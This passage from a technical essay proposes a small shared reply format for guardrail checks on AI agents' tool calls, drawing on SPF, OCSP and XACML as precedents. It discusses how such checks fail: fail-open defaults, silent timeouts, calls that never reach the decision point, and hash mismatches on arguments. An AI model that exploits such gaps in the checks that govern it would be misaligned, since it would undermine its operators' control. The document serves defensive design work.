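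Adapters also take more work than they first appear to. PayPal's gateway and its supporting services contain about 52,000 lines of code, though much of that handles billing and identity. The proxy silently dropped some of the gateway's metadata until the engineers listed it as permitted, and they discovered this only by testing against the real proxy. An earlier design lost usage records when a queue filled up. The gateway governs which models software may call, while a separate platform governs tools. Sasidharan and colleagues list extending the gateway to agents' tool calls as work in progress.

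Degiorgio and Chan (2026), engineers at Bloomberg, make the economic argument for a shared interface in *Interceptors for MCP*. They call the present situation the "MxN Middleware Crisis". A company with three agent platforms and five checks may need 15 integrations, one for each pair, while a shared interface would need 8. This would save money, but it doesn't show that adapters fail, because a company could still pay for all 15.

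### Would one decision point be enough?

A company could instead send every tool call to a single decision point. Shaw's comparison of four positions is good evidence that this removes one kind of disagreement. The delay was moderate, with a median decision time between 39.5 and 91.8 milliseconds depending on the position, or roughly 1.6 to 3.7 seconds over a task with 40 tool calls.

A single decision point can't rule on a call that never reaches it, as the large integers showed. It also doesn't remove the vendors. If it consults an outside fraud check before it answers, it has to interpret that check's replies, so the ambiguity moves from the gateway to the decision point. Shaw's system evaluated its own rules and had no outside replies to interpret.

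The company may also have no choice about the interface. If it uses Copilot Studio, it can run its own decision point behind Microsoft's web interface, but the agent will still accept only true or false and stop waiting after a second.

The fourth premise holds only in a narrower form than the usual one. A company with enough engineers can handle different words and formats, but not replies that omit whether the check finished or whether any rule applied. Vendors would have to supply that information, whatever words they use for it.

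### Three precedents for adoption and obedience

SPF lets the owner of an internet domain publish a record of which servers may send its email. The receiving server checks the sending server against that record. *RFC 7208* (Kitterman, 2014) defines seven possible results for this check, which closely match guardrail verdicts.

| SPF result | When it occurs | Closest guardrail verdict |
|---|---|---|
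| pass | The record authorizes the server | Allow |
| fail | The record excludes the server | Deny |
| softfail | The record marks the server as probably unauthorized | Warn |
| neutral | The record takes no position, or nothing in it matches | Abstain |
| none | The domain has no record | Abstain |
| temperror | The lookup fails for the moment | Error, and a retry may help |
| permerror | The record contains a mistake | Error, and a retry won't help |

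SPF shows that a standard can separate deny, error and abstain but still be simple enough for programmers to implement independently. It also spread, and since 2024 Gmail and Yahoo have required it from companies that send email in bulk.

Sharing a set of results didn't produce agreement on how to handle them. After a temperror, for example, the standard lets a receiver accept the message or ask the sender to try again later. The documentation for a Rust library on Docs.rs gives its own advice, "retry later" for a temperror and "reject or quarantine" for a permerror.

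One weakness in comparing guardrails with SPF is that guardrail vendors would have to change their products for somebody else's benefit. No vendor has to do that for SPF, because the receiver computes the result itself from a public record.

**Certificates.** A website proves its identity to a browser with a certificate. If somebody steals the site's secret key, the authority that issued the certificate can revoke it. A browser connecting to the site can ask the authority whether the certificate has been revoked. The protocol for these queries, OCSP, defines three answers (good, revoked and unknown) and several error replies, including "try later".

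Most browsers connected anyway if the certificate authority didn't answer. The authorities' servers were sometimes slow or down, and a hotel's Wi-Fi login page could block the query. A browser that refused to connect would have annoyed its users, who could switch to one that connected. But an attacker who could intercept a connection could usually block the query as well, so the check failed when users most needed it. In 2012, Google removed most of these online checks from Chrome and began distributing its own list of revoked certificates.

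Well-defined answers are therefore of little use without a rule for what to do when no answer arrives, and a receiver may resist such a rule if stopping hurts its own business. The precedent doesn't show that every receiver would resist, because browser makers lost users by stopping while other people suffered the fraud. A shop that holds a refund when its fraud check is down has to deal with the delay, but it also keeps the $900. A company that sells an agent platform is closer to the browser makers' position, which may be why Copilot Studio lets calls through by default.

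The access control standard XACML had separate results for deny, error and abstain from its first version in 2003, and later versions added detailed combining rules. Nordic APIs' *AuthZEN* calls XACML's adoption "relatively low" and says the number of competing products has grown. According to the article, enforcement code written for one engine can't work with another without substantial rewriting, which is the problem a standard was meant to solve.

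So a complete vocabulary isn't enough to win adoption. But the article gives no figures, is an introduction to XACML's successor, and doesn't show that the verdicts were the obstacle. XACML required companies to write their policies in a new XML-based language, a far larger commitment than reading a four-valued reply. AuthZEN standardizes the exchange but not the policy language, so its adoption will be a better test, though it became final only in January 2026.

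Together, the precedents suggest that vendors would adopt a small shared contract, especially if a powerful customer or platform insisted on it. They give much less support to the claim that receivers would obey rules that make them stop.

### Would the vocabulary shrink to allow and deny?

When products from many companies have to share a set of verdicts, the set tends to be small. AuthZEN has two values, and so does Copilot Studio. Microsoft's interface for outside checks also has a numeric reason code, but each security vendor chooses its own codes, so only the true or false value is shared. A vendor that can distinguish a suspected fraud from a missing rule would gain nothing from a contract with only two shared values.

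In PayPal's gateway, translating a request through a common format can drop fields that only one provider uses. The engineers therefore skip the common format where they can and pass the content through unchanged. One provider sends a signature that must come back with the next message, but some client programs discard fields they don't recognise, so the gateway hides the signature inside an identifier that clients have to return.

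A longer list of verdicts wouldn't solve this alone. Kachuee and colleagues use four decisions, but none represents a failed check. It would be better to send a plain allow or deny that is safe on its own and put the rest in separate fields. The objection is right that the shared decision will be small, but a vendor can still report an error as an error.

### Is it too early to standardize?

Current proposals are changing quickly. Within a year, Microsoft's specification turned its rewriting "effects" into a fifth verdict, and the MCP interceptor proposal dropped one of its three types. MCP's basic format for tool results may change too. Patodiya notes that the maintainers treat result handling as an open problem in their roadmap. One proposal, to clarify what clients show the model, was closed without being adopted, and another, to replace the current result fields, is still open. A contract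 that fixed all these details now would soon be out of date.

Waiting also has a downside, because companies are already building on the drafts. MCP Hangar, whose proxy has its own audit, warn and block modes, committed to the interceptor proposal in May 2026. WorkOS advises platform teams to build an internal version now so that they can move to the final standard by renaming things instead of redesigning them.

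Vendors could take a middle course like SPF's. *Sender Policy Framework (SPF) for Authorizing Use of Domains in E-Mail* (Schlitt and Wong, 2006), the first version, began as an individual draft and was published as an experiment. The standards-track version replaced it eight years later. Vendors could agree now on the difference between a refusal, an error and an abstention, which XACML has treated as separate since 2003, and leave approvals and rewrites for later. A contract this small would largely avoid the objection, which does succeed against a large one.

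### A valid verdict can still be wrong

A guardrail could follow a contract perfectly and still approve a fraudulent refund. In one run of Jing and colleagues' experiment, for example, a model forced into a valid format let more forbidden operations through. The contract might do harm if buyers took the vendor's certificate of conformance as proof of safety.

Existing tests are narrow. Palo Alto Networks provides a test prompt that always produces a "Block", so a customer can confirm that the connection works and the agent follows the verdict. The prompt doesn't show whether the product detects a real attack, or what the agent does when the service is down. Microsoft's test cases check that its software kits return identical verdicts. But its Python and Node kits load the same core program, so identical results are weak evidence that another company's implementation would return the same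 verdicts.

SPF has the same limitation. A "pass" means the domain authorized the server, and a spammer can authorize servers for a domain the spammer owns. The result is still useful because receivers treat it as one fact among several. They would need to treat verdicts under a shared contract the same way, and buyers would need separate figures for how often a check is wrong. Conformance tests could cover failures as well as normal replies, for example by switching the check off, delaying its answer or sending a value the receiver doesn't recognize. Those tests would have exposed several of the faults described above.

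### Would large vendors shape the contract?

Security vendors already follow Microsoft's rules. Palo Alto Networks and Zenity have both adapted their products to Copilot Studio's interface, and Microsoft set that interface's two values, its one-second limit and its default. Without a shared contract, vendors still have to follow Microsoft's rules for its agents, and another company's rules for the next platform.

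A formal standard could make this worse if it required everyone to follow one company's choices. Microsoft owns its Agent Control Specification, and publishing the code under an open licence doesn't give competitors a vote on the next version. By contrast, three of the four leads of the interceptor proposal's working group come from Bloomberg, which uses agents and doesn't sell guardrails. But large users have their own preferences, and small companies have no seat in either group.

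The risk would be lower if a neutral body owned the text and required working implementations from at least two unrelated companies before approving anything. A small contract also gives a large vendor less to shape.

### The smallest contract that would help

The surviving premises support five fields in each reply:

| Field | Values | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| `decision` | `allow` or `deny` | A simple receiver runs a call that it should stop |
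| `evaluation` | `completed`, `not_applicable`, `temporary_error` or `permanent_error` | Somebody takes an outage or a missing rule for a refusal |
| `conclusion` | `allow`, `deny` or `none` | A rule on trial blocks customers, or an auditor counts a trial denial as a stopped refund |
| `request` | A hash of the tool's name and arguments as the check received them | A verdict on a call without an amount covers a $900 refund |
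| `policy` | The version of the rules | An auditor judges the refund by later rules |

`decision` is for receivers that understand nothing else, and `conclusion` is what the rules themselves determined. They differ in observe mode, where `decision` is always `allow`. This resembles Shaw's two decision fields, except that the field a simple program is likely to read is the one that is safe to obey. For the $900 refund, the replies would look like this:

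| Situation | `decision` | `evaluation` | `conclusion` |
|---|---|---|---|
| A $500 limit forbids the refund | deny | completed | deny |
| The same limit, in observe mode | **allow** | completed | deny |
| No refund rule, in a check that authorizes refunds | deny | not_applicable | none |
| No refund rule, in a check that can only veto | **allow** | not_applicable | none |
| The check's database is down | deny | temporary_error | none |
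| A rule reads a field that the request lacks | deny | permanent_error | none |

Each vendor would also publish whether its check grants authority or can only veto, whether the check runs before or after the action, and how long the receiver should wait.

The receiver would have three duties. It must not run a call on `deny`, unless it reads the other fields and the operator has set a different rule for errors or abstentions. It must treat and record as an error any reply that is late, missing or unreadable, or that contains an unknown value. It must also record what happened to the call. A gateway that combines several verdicts should use `evaluation` and `conclusion`, so that it doesn't count an abstention as a refusal.

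Several of these pieces exist already. *VeriWeave Govern* (2026) rejects malformed requests, sends unknown actions to review and denies prohibited ones. It also includes a hash of the policy set in every response. In Shaw's system, the decision point specifies whether the software around the agent should fail open or closed. AuthZEN leaves the contents of its `context` object open, so a working group could add the extra fields there without inventing another format.

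The `request` field is the hardest to get right. The refund tool would hash the call it is about to run and refuse if the result differs from the hash in that field, which would reveal an amount lost anywhere on the way. This requires both sides to write the arguments in exactly the same form before hashing them, and Shaw's hook failed at this step on large integers. A number that can't be written in the agreed form should therefore produce an error.

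With this contract, Ruth and Owen would no longer disagree about vendor B, because its reply would show whether a rule had refused the refund. Vendor C's silence would count as an error, so every hook that now exits quietly would have to print `not_applicable`. That is a real burden for people with working hooks. Vendor A would still find a bank account number in the note, and the shop would still have to decide whether that matters. The five premises don't support a shared list of harms, a common scale for scores or a single policy language.

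### Who could require it

Standards bodies can write a contract but can't make anyone use it. The OpenID Foundation could publish it as an addition to AuthZEN, and the MCP maintainers could build it into interceptors. Conformance tests would give vendors a modest incentive to adopt it, since they could advertise that they pass.

**NIST** has a suitable programme but cannot compel private companies to follow its guidance. NIST says its AI Agent Standards Initiative aims to foster "industry-led technical standards" and an interoperable ecosystem of agents. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the initiative's focus includes how agents receive permissions and how companies log and audit agents' activity, so verdicts would fit. Pillsbury, a law firm, listed participation deadlines in March and April 2026, so a new proposal would have to wait for a later round. NIST's guidance does become binding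 when a government agency or a large company writes it into a purchase contract.

**European harmonized standards** have more legal weight. European standards bodies write them at the European Commission's request, and a company that follows one is presumed to meet the AI Act requirements that the standard covers. A standard on logging could require high-risk systems to record whether each check finished. It probably wouldn't apply to a shop's refund agent, but a vendor that sells to banks and hospitals might well use the same reply format for all its customers.

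Buyers could act soonest. Gmail and Yahoo required SPF without waiting for a law, and security vendors adapted to Copilot Studio because Microsoft's customers were there. A single shop has less leverage, but before it signs, it can ask a vendor for a table of failures like PayPal's and for three sample replies: one for a refund that a rule forbids, one for a refund that no rule covers, and one from a check whose database is switched off. If any two replies are identical, an adapter can't tell those cases apart.
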